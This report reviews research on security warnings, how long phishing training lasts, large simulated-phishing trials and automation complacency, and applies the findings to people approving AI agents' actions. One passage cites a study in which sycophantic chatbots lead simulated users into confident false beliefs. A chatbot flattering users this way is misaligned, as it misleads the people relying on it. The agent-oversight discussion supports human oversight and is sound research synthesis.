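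Labelling the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings that were more explicit slightly reduced trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them.

The difference between perception and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The longest warning reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only one was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four tests of the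 explicit warnings met that standard. Still, the results make it unlikely that either warning helped much.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that labelling a chatbot as AI made little difference to how much it persuaded people. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 after people talked to an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points after they talked to a labelled one. Of those shown the label, 97.8% remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. People can notice and remember a label that doesn't help them, so a useful warning may have to explain what the system is doing.

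Neither experiment shows what happens when people see the same warning every day. Ibrahim and colleagues measured each person once, immediately after a chat in which the user sent eight messages, and the persuasion results also come from a single encounter. People seem likely to habituate to a banner that never changes, so even its small effect on trust may fade.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians (2026)* examines repeated exchanges, but with simulated users. These users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and updated their beliefs rationally, yet some still became confident in false ideas. They quickly grew sceptical of a very sycophantic chatbot but could miss milder sycophancy. This suggests a warning can fail even if the user keeps paying attention to it.

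### What carries over to approval prompts

Approval prompts appear far more often than the warnings in the phone trial did. A user who sees 100 a day would pass the students' three-week total on the first day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If their odds of refusal fell at the same rate per prompt as the students' did with the unchanging warning, the testers would refuse about 5% after 50 prompts, which matches Anthropic's result.

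The match may be a coincidence, especially since Anthropic's later tests may have reached less careful people. If refusals kept declining at the same rate, there would be only about one in 1,000 after 200 prompts. The decline probably levels off before then, but the phone trial was too short to show where.

Other differences suggest that agent users may do worse than the students. The students knew exactly what to look for, and more than a third of their warnings contained a dangerous permission. Almost all approval prompts from agents are harmless, so the prevalence effect should add to habituation. The students could also easily refuse an app because there were others to choose from, while refusing an agent's action can hold up the whole task.

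Changing the appearance of every prompt would probably help for a while. In the phone trial, each student saw each of the 16 designs only four or five times over three weeks. A user who gets 100 prompts a day would see each design about six times on the first day, so the novelty could wear off much sooner.

It may work better to reserve a distinctive prompt for dangerous actions and require a different response, such as typing the name of the folder the agent is about to delete. This would also reduce carry-over from routine prompts. But the software has to recognise which actions are dangerous, and an attack that looks routine would still get the ordinary prompt. The students also had an easier decision because their warnings named the danger in plain words. Changing a prompt's colour won't help users who can't tell what the prompt would allow.

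## How long people remember security training

Several researchers have taught people about security once and tested them again weeks or months later. In some studies the benefit seems to vanish within a month, while in others most of it remains after five months. The studies differ in what they measured, how much people initially learned, and how many came back for the later test. These differences probably explain more of the disagreement than variation in how fast people forget.

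### Up to a year after a tutorial in a German public office

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a German state office that keeps land records and has about 2,200 employees. All employees had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. In the phishing part, instructors showed example emails, asked the audience which were fraudulent, and explained how to find the real address behind a link.

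The researchers tested a different group at each delay, so nobody could improve by repeating the test. Each person judged screenshots of 20 emails, half of them phishing, while playing the part of an employee called Martin Müller. The groups had 34 to 72 members.

The study measured sensitivity, or how well people tell phishing from legitimate email, with a statistic called d′ (d-prime). Someone who guesses scores 0 on average. Someone who catches 84% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 16% of legitimate ones scores about 2. The average score was 1.11 before the tutorial and 2.13 just after it, then 1.60 at four months, 1.46 at six and 1.39 at eight. The four-month group did significantly better than the people tested before the tutorial (p = 0.034), but the six-month group did not (p = 0.123). Reinheimer and colleagues therefore recommend a reminder after half a year and note that security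 standards usually specify training only once a year.

These scores imply that staff kept 48% of the original gain at four months, 34% at six and 27% at eight. However, a group tested for the first time at 12 months, without a reminder, scored 1.55, which is 43% of the gain. People don't usually remember more as time passes, so the rise is probably due to chance or differences between the groups. The fall between four and eight months is about as large as this rise, so it could have the same explanation.

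The groups may also have differed from the start. Employees who had missed the main round of tutorials in October all went into the two groups tested just before and just after training. If these employees were, for example, busier or less interested in security than their colleagues, the later groups were compared with an unusual baseline.

### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

Suppose 40% of staff catch a planted danger before a course, 60% just after it and 50% six months later, with 50 different people tested each time. The initial gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 1 to 39. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is significant. Half of the gain remains at six months, but the interval for those 10 points runs from −9 to 29. It includes zero, so the gain is "no longer significant", although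 10 points is still the best estimate. With 500 people in each group, the interval would run from 4 to 16, and the same 10-point gain would be significant.

In the German study, the six-month group led the untrained staff by 0.35, and the published averages and spreads imply an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The data fit anything from no remaining benefit to four-fifths of the original gain. The difference between the four-month and six-month groups was only 0.14, about half of its standard error. The study shows that the benefit shrank considerably after the tutorial, but it gives almost no evidence of any particular change between the fourth month and the sixth.

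### Two follow-ups at five months

Two of the same researchers later helped test people at five months, to find out when in that gap a reminder should come. For *Phishing awareness and education* (2022), Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues turned the material into an online course that took students 108 minutes on average. Students had to pass exercises after each chapter to continue. They caught 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% just after it and 85% five months later, so they kept about 80% of the gain.

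These figures cover only 16 of the 46 students who started. The students judged the same screenshots all three times, and no comparison group took the tests without the course, so practice may explain part of the result.

Students remembered some lessons better than others. Before the course they caught 66% of emails whose links led to an unrelated address, and they caught all of them both just after the course and five months later. For addresses with a small misspelling, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", the rate rose from 46% before the course to 71% just after it, then fell to 42% five months later. Students seem to have remembered to look at the address but stopped reading it letter by letter.

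In the study by Berens and colleagues, the share of phishing emails that students missed rose from 10% to 15% between the second and third tests, while the share of legitimate emails they wrongly flagged fell from 9% to 6%. This suggests that the students had become more willing to treat a doubtful email as safe, as people do when targets are rare, though with 16 students the change could be chance (p = 0.053). Berens and colleagues instead report that students drifted back towards being overcautious after five months.

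A second follow-up tested a much shorter lesson, a five-minute video. Berens, Mossano and Volkamer (2023), in *Taking 5 minutes protects you for 5 months*, showed it to some of the people they had recruited online but not the rest. When participants pointed at a link, half saw its real address beside the mouse pointer, and the others saw it only in the status bar at the bottom of the window. Of the 193 people who finished the first test, 79 are in the five-month results.

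The video's title claim holds for only one of the two displays. Among people who saw addresses beside the pointer, those who had watched the video caught 82% of phishing emails after five months, significantly more than the 64% caught by those who had not. With the status bar, the figures were 60% and 50%, which was not a significant difference. These groups had only 24 and 20 members, so this may be another benefit that shrank without disappearing.

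The display may have mattered because it affected whether people used what they had learned. Just after the video, everyone who had watched it mentioned links when explaining how they judged the emails, but five months later some of those with the status bar no longer did. Unlike the student study, this study also gave both tests to people who never saw the video. Their results barely changed (from 64% to 63% with one display and from 50% to 46% with the other), so practice and news about phishing probably had little effect.

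The video paper also compares results from earlier studies, including studies of a 30-minute game and of the video's first version. The last column of the table below is the gain that remained divided by the original gain. For the newer video, the "before" figures come from people who didn't watch it.

| Training | Delay | Phishing caught before | Just after | At follow-up | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
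| Tutorial, 3–4 hours | 4 months | 62% | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Online course, 108 minutes | 5 months | 63% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Game, 30 minutes | 5 months | 57% | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| First video, 5 minutes | 2 months | 43% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| Newer video, address beside pointer | 5 months | 64% | 89% | 82% | 72% |
| Newer video, address in status bar | 5 months | 50% | 81% | 60% | 34% |

The effects of longer training did not last longer in these studies. The tutorial took the most time and had the smallest initial effect, perhaps because phishing was only one of its three topics and people in an audience of up to forty could sit through it without paying attention. But the studies tested different people with different emails, so the table can't show which format is best.

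### Knowledge that fades within a month

Sikolia, Biros and Zhang (2023) report that people forgot their training much faster. In their study, a training session raised scores on a security quiz by 12–17%, but the gain wore off within a month. Technical knowledge faded first. Zhang's earlier paper, *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training* (2018), describes two pilot experiments with closely matching results.

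Zhang tested students in three sections of a university course. They took a 20-question quiz, had a lesson in class a week later and took the same quiz again. Half the questions were about everyday computer use and half were more technical. Average scores rose from about 12.5 to between 14.1 and 14.7. One section took a third quiz after 15 days, another after 30 and the last after 45, and their average scores were 12.9, 12.8 and 13.0 respectively.

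Students had lost most of the gain after 15 days, and those tested later did no worse. The section tested at 45 days scored significantly higher than it had at the start. Zhang suspects that by then only the more motivated students were still coming to class, since only 74 of about 150 took all the tests.

The quiz questions may explain part of the rise and fall. The first two quizzes had identical questions, while the third had slightly different ones. Students may have done better on the second quiz partly because they had seen the questions before, and lost that advantage on the third. A section that took all three quizzes without the lesson would have shown how much this mattered. The evidence that technical knowledge fades first is also uneven. Practical knowledge was significantly above its starting level after 15 and 45 days but not after 30, while technical knowledge was not significantly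 above its starting level at any of these times.

In Zhang's other experiment, students practised judging emails for five minutes once or twice a week for six weeks. A week after the last session, they received a fake demand for $2,000 that appeared to come from the university's finance office. About 10% of the trained students fell for it, compared with 20% of the untrained ones. Practising twice a week instead of once made no measurable difference. The fake demand tested behaviour rather than knowledge, but it was sent only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection faded along with the quiz scores.

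### What people do after 28 days

*School of Phish* (Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2009) tested the behaviour of 515 people in a trial of PhishGuru, one of the first systems for embedded training. Those who had received its short lesson still benefited after 28 days, and a second lesson helped further.

This is compatible with the quiz results, because someone may forget what a technical term means and still hesitate before typing a password into an unfamiliar page. PhishGuru also taught one narrow skill at the moment people needed it, while the course covered many topics in a single class. However, embedded training reaches only people who click, as Berens and colleagues point out, so studies of it can't measure how long the lesson would last for everyone else.

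Slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory describe an earlier PhishGuru trial with a Portuguese internet provider. The slides conclude that customers retained what they had learned for a week, because their results on day 7 did not differ significantly from those on day 2. But a small study can fail to detect forgetting, just as the German study could have failed to detect a remaining benefit.

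### Why the answers range from one month to half a year

A quiz measures knowledge or skill under good conditions. In the German tests, people had nothing to do except look for phishing, half of the emails were fraudulent, and most screenshots showed the link's real address. In a working inbox, phishing is rare and people are trying to get something else done. An employee can therefore still know how to spot phishing but no longer be alert for it. Annual courses may have this problem. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found no significant relationship at a large US health system between recent annual training and failing a simulated phishing test.

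Voluntary follow-up tests tend to make training look more durable than it is. Suppose a course raises detection by 20 percentage points, and six months later half the staff have kept the full gain and half have lost it. The true average gain is 10 points. If 80% of those who kept the gain agree to another test, but only 40% of those who lost it do, the measured average will be about 13 points. The tests for the German tutorial were voluntary, although attendance at the tutorial was compulsory.

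How long training seems to last also depends on how large its initial effect was. If people forget half of what they learned, a course that raised detection by 44 points still has a 22-point benefit, while one that raised it by 18 points has only a nine-point benefit. A study of ordinary size will usually detect the 22-point benefit and miss the nine-point one, so the second course seems to expire sooner even though people forgot both at the same rate.

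Employers should therefore not assume that training stops working after either one month or six. In the phishing studies that followed up at four to six months, people kept between a third and four-fifths of their improvement from training, at least when they knew they were looking for phishing. It is less certain how much of this improvement carries over to their everyday email.

### Four kinds of reminder

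Reinheimer and colleagues also tried to renew the tutorial's effect six months later by giving four more groups one reminder each and testing them immediately. One group read an illustrated text, one watched a video that turned the same content into a story, and one explored two interactive phishing emails with marked spots that revealed explanations. These three reminders typically took seven to ten minutes. The fourth group read a shorter text, which took about three minutes.

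The video group scored 1.80, the interactive group 1.73, the long-text group 1.61 and the short-text group 1.56. According to the paper, all except the short-text group did significantly better than staff had before the tutorial. The p-values for the long text (0.005) and the short text (0.075) are hard to reconcile, because the scores differ by only 0.05 and the groups were almost the same size.

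Comparing these groups with untrained staff also counts whatever people still remembered from the tutorial as an effect of the reminders. The six-month group without a reminder scored 1.46. The video group scored 0.34 higher than that, the interactive email group 0.27, the text group 0.15 and the short text group 0.10. With 31 to 43 people in each reminder group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The interactive emails also made people more likely to call any email phishing, which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

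The paper reports that the video and the interactive emails still worked another six months later. It is inconsistent about the text, which the results section reports as significantly better than the starting point but the discussion does not. This may come from two ways of counting. In the text group, the researchers could match answers across both tests for only 17 people, who scored 1.93. When everyone in each group is included, the scores are 1.54 for the text, 1.73 for the video and 1.69 for the interactive emails. People who had received no reminder and took the test for the first time scored 1.55.

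The video and the interactive emails are reasonable choices, mostly because a reminder takes under ten minutes, while another tutorial would take three or four hours. The office decided to send both to all staff every six months. But the trial doesn't establish that they work better than text, or even better than no reminder.

### When to repeat training

The timing of repeated lessons may matter as much as their format. In a seminar, *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, Xin Luo of the University of New Mexico described a trial that compared three schedules of embedded training among more than 8,000 employees over eight months. An expanding schedule, in which the gaps between lessons presumably grow longer, had the greatest effect on long-term retention.

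The seminar abstract gives no figures, so the advantage could be large or trivial. It also reports that expanding the schedule worked better than "maintaining or expanding" it. The second "expanding" is probably a mistake, meant to refer to a schedule in which the gaps became shorter.

An expanding schedule makes sense if each lesson slows later forgetting, as research on the spacing effect suggests. Suppose staff lose half of a course's benefit in three months, and each refresher restores the full benefit and doubles the time it takes to lose half of it again. Refreshers at months 3, 9 and 21 would then keep the benefit at or above half its original level. Refreshers every three months would keep the average benefit higher, but staff would need seven of them by month 21, which would take more than twice as much working time.

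Even if one schedule clearly worked better, that wouldn't show that people remembered more, because each lesson in embedded training also comes with a simulated attack.

### Training about AI agents

The training in these studies covered email and general computer security, not AI agents. The closest evidence for agents comes from HAT-Lab, whose participants reported at the end of a single session what they intended to do.

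In both phishing follow-ups at five months, people were much better at noticing an unrelated address than a misspelled one. Among those who had watched the video and saw addresses beside the pointer, detection of misspellings fell from 80% to 57%, while detection of the other tricks stayed at 90% or more. These results come from only 15 people in one study and 16 in the other, but they suggest that a simple rule about where to look lasts longer than a habit of close inspection. Training for agent users might therefore teach a rule such as checking what the agent has just read before allowing it to send anything.

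Agents also change faster than email does, so a course can become outdated while people still remember it. If an employer taught its staff in spring 2026 to read every Claude Code approval prompt, many of them would have been seeing few of these prompts by autumn, because automated review had become the default. A follow-up test might show that staff remembered the skill perfectly, even though they now rarely used it.

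## Repeated simulated phishing in large organisations

Simulated phishing tests people in their ordinary inboxes on a working day, when they aren't expecting it. Some large employers have tested the same staff this way for months or years, usually with embedded training for anyone who fails. A few have also kept a randomly chosen control group that receives the same emails but no training. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the training from everything else that changes over the same period.

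Older evidence mostly favoured training. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, concluded from a meta-analysis that training significantly improves people's ability to detect phishing. Their analysis mixed real-world and role-playing tests, and 45 of the 82 papers they reviewed reported too little data to use. The large field trials have been much less encouraging.

### More failures after a voluntary lesson

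For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails at random times. The company randomly assigned half of the employees to embedded training, in which anyone who entered a password on the fake website or enabled macros in an attachment saw a page that explained the mistake and offered a video and quizzes. Reading it was optional. The other half saw no page.

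Employees in the training half did worse, clicking 3,593 times (on about 6.1% of emails) compared with 3,087 times (about 5.2%) in the other half. They also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 compared with 2,155). Differences this large in a randomised trial are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the company had already been running simulated phishing with lessons, so many people in the control group had probably seen a lesson before. The trial is therefore better evidence of the value of continuing such lessons than of the value of the first one.

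A warning on the email itself made far more difference. A third of the employees saw no warnings, and they clicked on about 10% of the simulated emails. The others saw either a short or a detailed warning above each one, and both groups clicked on fewer than 4%. This gap probably overstates how much warnings would help in ordinary use. The company put them only on its simulated emails, so employees could learn that a warning meant a test, and nobody saw enough warnings to become very habituated to them.

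The company in the trial had also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees as a whole showed no sign of tiring, and used it at a steady rate for all 15 months. Some individuals may have given up while others started, since 90% of those who reported anything did so no more than six times.

### Reminders without lessons

Embedded training combines a lesson with a reminder that phishing exists. To find out which matters, Lain, Jost and colleagues (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. They counted a test as failed only if the employee entered login details on the fake website.

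The company told the control group nothing when they failed. Another group saw a lesson immediately, and a third received an email the next morning with a link to the lesson. After a first failure, people in a fourth group received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training.

Among people who failed at least once, 31% of the control group failed again, compared with 22% of those given the immediate lesson, 14% of those given the delayed one and 15% of those sent the warning email. All three groups did significantly better than the control group, though the immediate lesson's advantage comes largely from the difference in how many people failed every test (one, compared with ten in the control group).

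The warning email worked at least as well as the immediate lesson, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, usually because they were busy or already knew what it was. "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test," one said. The few who did read it felt they already knew the advice, although they had failed all three tests.

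The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reminder, because the email also contained a threat and involved the employee's manager. A plain "that was a test" message would have been a better comparison, but the researchers did not try one. The groups were also small, and the warning email's advantage of about 6 points over the immediate lesson had a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points in favour of the warning to 3 in favour of the lesson.

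They also tried to reward caution by offering chocolates for correctly reporting a simulated email. This did not increase reports or reduce failures.

### A small benefit at a US health system

The trial by Ho and colleagues is the largest with a control group. In it, 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson, or only an error page if they were in the control group. On average across the ten emails used, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the employees assigned to lessons. The published difference is 1.7 percentage points.

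This average understates the effect on people who saw a lesson, because only employees who had already clicked saw one. By the end of the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once, and by the end of the eighth, 56% had. If that share rose evenly, about 30% of employees had clicked before a typical later email. If only they benefited, their benefit would have to be about 6 percentage points to produce the average of 1.7. The average is the figure that matters to the organisation, because an attacker can also reach employees who have not yet failed a test. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

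The four kinds of lesson worked about equally well, with average click rates between 11.9% and 12.2%. The lessons either were plain web pages or asked questions, and they used either the email that the employee had just clicked on or a generic example. Between 37% and 51% of training sessions ended immediately, depending on the kind of lesson, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. If the content hardly matters and most people don't read it, the reminder may well account for most of the benefit here too.

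Interactive lessons might help those who finish them. Employees who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking in later phishing simulations than those who received interactive lessons but never finished one. Ho and colleagues suspect that the lesson itself was partly responsible, because people who completed the plain pages showed no such advantage. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing a plain page required only clicking a button at the end, so the people who finished interactive lessons may have been more conscientious to begin with.

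Employees took the health system's annual security course at different times of year, so the researchers could compare clicking by time since training. Recent training made little difference. For every 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking fell by about 0.2% (odds ratio 0.998, 95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), or about 2% over a year.

The course very probably didn't have a substantial benefit that faded gradually over the year, since this study, unlike the German tutorial study, was large enough to detect one. But the study can't show that the course had no effect, because everyone had to take it. A benefit that lasted for years or disappeared within days would also leave click rates almost unchanged through the year.

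### A fall of half without a control group

The most favourable recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), by Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues. They studied more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies owned by one European group. The companies sent each employee up to ten simulated phishing emails during 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

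Tóth and colleagues attribute this fall to the combination of tests, immediate feedback and compulsory lessons. They describe no control group, so the fall could also reflect easier emails, changes in staff or other events that year. The companies also ran security sessions for all staff in June and October, but the researchers saw no significant short-term change after them.

The paper also claims that people who failed and completed the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again. The researchers actually observed that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which is different from a 70% reduction in risk. Most people don't repeat a rare mistake, with or without a lesson. In the 15-month trial at ETH Zurich's partner company, roughly 73% of people who clicked and had no lesson never clicked again, assuming about half of all clickers were in the control group.

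Changes in staff and working patterns also affected the monthly figures. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but caused about a quarter of the failures, so their failure rate was at least three times that of their colleagues. They may have had less training, and they also knew less about what a normal company email looked like. A month with many new employees will have a higher failure rate even if everyone else is as careful as before.

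Holidays, by contrast, lower the measured failure rate. In the summer, about a quarter of employees were away in any given week. If the usual failure rate is 4.2% and a quarter of recipients never open the email, the measured rate falls to about 3.2%. The actual summer average was 3.1%, so absence could explain nearly all of the drop.

### How an easier email can look like learning

Simulated phishing emails vary widely in how many people they fool. At the US health system, a fake account suspension fooled fewer than 2% of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. A message about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%, so even emails on similar subjects can differ.

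In the trial's control group, 20.4% of employees clicked on the health system's fake traffic ticket and 11.1% clicked on its fake DocuSign request. A company without a control group that sent everyone the traffic ticket in month 1 and the DocuSign request in month 12 would thus see its click rate fall by 46% even if nobody learned anything.

Now suppose the company also gives lessons, and they work as well as those in the trial. The click rate in month 12 would be 10.0%, and the company could report that training had cut clicking by half, from 20.4%. But 9.3 points of that 10.4-point drop would come from using an email that was easier to recognise, and only 1.1 from the lessons.

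If the company sent the same two emails in the opposite order, the rate would rise from 11.1% to 18.3%. Training would appear to have made people more careless, even though the rate would have reached 20.4% without it.

The emails that Tóth and colleagues used varied at least as much. The most successful fooled 36% of recipients and the least successful fooled nobody, and different groups received different emails. Among the seasonal emails, a Black Friday offer fooled 1.6% of recipients and a holiday gift fooled 2.3%. Both were presumably sent late in the year. They may have been easy to recognise, or the staff may have become more careful by then. The figures fit both explanations, because nobody received the same emails in January.

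A control group that gets the same emails in the same months solves this problem. Employers without one can at least rate the difficulty of each email beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the NIST Phish Scale, which rates an email by how many warning signs it contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. These ratings are approximate, and even a modest error could hide an effect as small as the one at the health system, or make one appear where there is none.

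### How much one failure affects the next test

People who fail one simulated phishing test are more likely to fail the next. This could mean that failing makes them less careful, or that some people are always more likely to click. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate these explanations using records from 17 tests of 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked 20.0% of the time if they had clicked on the previous email, and 9.3% of the time if they had not.

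Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson that followed raises the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that estimates each person's lasting tendency to click. The higher figure comes from a model that also adjusts for people's earlier clicks and reports, but may not account for all the lasting differences between them.

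Comparing people only with themselves would give the wrong answer about how a click affects later behaviour. Someone who clicks on exactly one of ten emails never clicks on the next one, so the click seems to have made them more careful even if it happened at random. When Hydari and colleagues ran this kind of analysis, a click appeared to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points, a result they reject as a statistical artefact.

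Their own range also depends on assumptions. A month of overwork could make a careful person click on two emails in a row, and neither model would fully account for such a temporary lapse. The true effect could then be below 1.4 points, or even negative.

These results are compatible with the small benefit at the health system. Ho and colleagues compared people who were due to get a lesson after clicking to people who were not. At the university, everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so Hydari and colleagues compared people who had clicked to people who had not. A lesson could help people who clicked and still leave them at greater risk than if they had never clicked.

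People also tended to repeat the same kind of mistake. In the model with the higher estimate, clicking on one simulated phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points if the two shared no persuasive tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and by 11.1 points if their tactics were identical. A program that varies the tactics in its emails may therefore record fewer repeat failures without making anyone better at resisting a particular tactic.

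### Why the trials disagree

| Study | Staff and duration | Comparison group | Lesson after failing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 for 15 months | Random, no lesson | Voluntary | Clicks on 6.1% of emails with lessons, 5.2% without |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 for six weeks | Random, not told they had failed | Voluntary in the group shown here | 22% failed again with an immediate lesson, 31% without |
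| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 for eight months | Random, error page only | Voluntary | Click rate 1.7 points lower with lessons |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 for 12 months | None described | Compulsory | Failures fell from 8.5% to 4.2% |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 for 44 months | None without lessons | Shown to everyone who clicked | One click raised the chance of the next by 1.4 to 7.1 points |

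The large fall comes from the only study in the table that simply compared failure rates at the beginning and end of a year, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the fall. But the three trials with randomised control groups also disagree with one another.

The time between emails may explain part of that disagreement. Lessons and warnings clearly reduced repeat failures when the tests came about two weeks apart, but the benefit was small with monthly emails. In the 15-month trial, employees received an email about every two months, and those assigned to lessons did slightly worse than the rest. This pattern would result if a failed test mainly made people more alert for a few weeks. Lain and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the PhishGuru trial, in which the benefit was still measurable after 28 days.

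But only three trials show this pattern, and they differed in many other ways. A fading reminder also can't explain why lessons made people worse in the longest trial. An employer could test the explanation by randomly assigning staff to different gaps between phishing tests. If the explanation is right, a company that sends one test every three months mostly measures how careful people are after the last reminder has worn off.

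The definition of failure also varies between trials. At the health system, anyone who clicked on the link failed. In the six-week trial, an employee could click, look at the website, become suspicious and leave without failing. The immediate lesson significantly reduced how often people entered their login details, but not how often they clicked, so counting only clicks would have missed its benefit.

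It is unclear whether compulsory lessons work better than voluntary ones. Tóth and colleagues made theirs compulsory because the 15-month trial had tested only voluntary lessons, but they had no control group and so couldn't measure the difference. In the six-week trial, employees who received the warning email had to take a lesson after a second failure. The researchers found no significant benefit from this, but only 21 people in the group they examined had failed twice or more. The health system's annual course was also compulsory, and there was no clear benefit from having taken it recently.

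### Careful, reassured or resentful

The drop in repeat failures in the six-week trial is the best evidence that failing a test makes people more careful. Many of the employees interviewed afterwards said they needed regular reminders to stay alert. At the university, people who had clicked on one email were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next one, so some may have become more willing to report phishing even though their risk of clicking did not fall.

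Some employees draw the wrong conclusion from a failed test. After the 15-month trial, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. In the interviews after the six-week trial, some employees had mistaken the page for a security system that had stopped a real attack. Others believed that nearly all the phishing they received at work was a test and that falling for it therefore did no harm.

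This could explain why employees with access to lessons clicked more often in the longer trial. The evidence is only suggestive, because few people answered the questionnaire. They also answered anonymously, so the researchers couldn't check whether those who felt safe were the ones who kept clicking. In HAT-Lab, some people similarly trusted the agent more after seeing a security alert. If an employer tests agent users with a fake attack, a message afterwards should make clear that no safeguard stopped it.

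Hydari and colleagues also think that a friendly lesson can embolden people by showing them that clicking has no consequences. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson were 8.0 points more likely to click next time than people who had not clicked. For those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out, the figure was 6.9 points. The difference is small, and people chose how long to stay, so it may arise because people who read whatever a link shows them also click on more links.

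The design of the lesson may matter more than the time people spend on it. The increase in later clicking was smaller, at about 1.3 points, when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited. When the page also told people how to report phishing, the increase almost disappeared. But the university did not assign these designs at random. There were only 17 lessons, each paired with its own email, so the better lessons may have followed emails that people were less likely to fall for twice.

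There is less evidence of resentment. Most of the 25 employees interviewed after the six-week trial accepted the tests, and several were glad to have made their mistake in a safe setting. A few were annoyed, including one who was upset about failing but said they would look more closely at the next email. The company had run such tests for years. Only about one in eight of those invited agreed to an interview, so the people who resented the tests most may have declined. Ho and colleagues cite other research that links simulated phishing to stress, lower confidence and fatigue.

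Some security managers, including the head of security at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, want harsher consequences for people who fail repeatedly. The six-week trial showed that a mild threat, in the form of a warning email, can reduce failures for a while, but the trial was too short to show whether threats lead people to hide their mistakes. Few people report their mistakes as it is, and in the 15-month trial only 6% of the employees who fell for a simulated email and saw no lesson reported it straight away.

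## Drivers, baggage screeners and clinicians who supervise automation for long periods

Drivers of partly automated cars, airport baggage screeners and doctors who use AI spend hours at a time relying on a machine or watching a screen for rare dangers, whereas simulated phishing takes up only a few seconds of an employee's month. Researchers have followed such people for between one month and four years. Earlier laboratory experiments showed that people miss more failures when a machine is consistently reliable.

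### Steady reliability and competing tasks

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they describe as the first evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group caught substantially fewer failures than the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

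Tiredness alone doesn't explain this, because it should also have affected the people who only monitored. Participants seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that needed it more, as the opportunity-cost model of vigilance predicts.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid raised no alarm.

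### What people learn from a failure in training

Letting people experience a failure may work better than telling them one could happen. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the rest only heard that it might fail.

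People who had seen misses later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the aid gave no alarm). But they trusted its diagnoses as much as the other participants did and made as many commission errors (acting on wrong advice). The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have failed to detect a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests that people learn to doubt the particular function that failed.

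Agent users can make both kinds of error. A user makes an omission error by approving a harmful command because the automated reviewer didn't flag it. Hiring the wrong person because the agent recommended a doctored CV is a commission error. If Bahner and colleagues are right, practice with one kind of error may do little to prevent the other.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. They report that failures affected people's behaviour more than time spent with the aid did. This fits the earlier calculation, in which one noticed failure outweighs hundreds of actions without one. These experiments don't show how long the effect lasts once people return to ordinary work.

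### A month with a partly automated car

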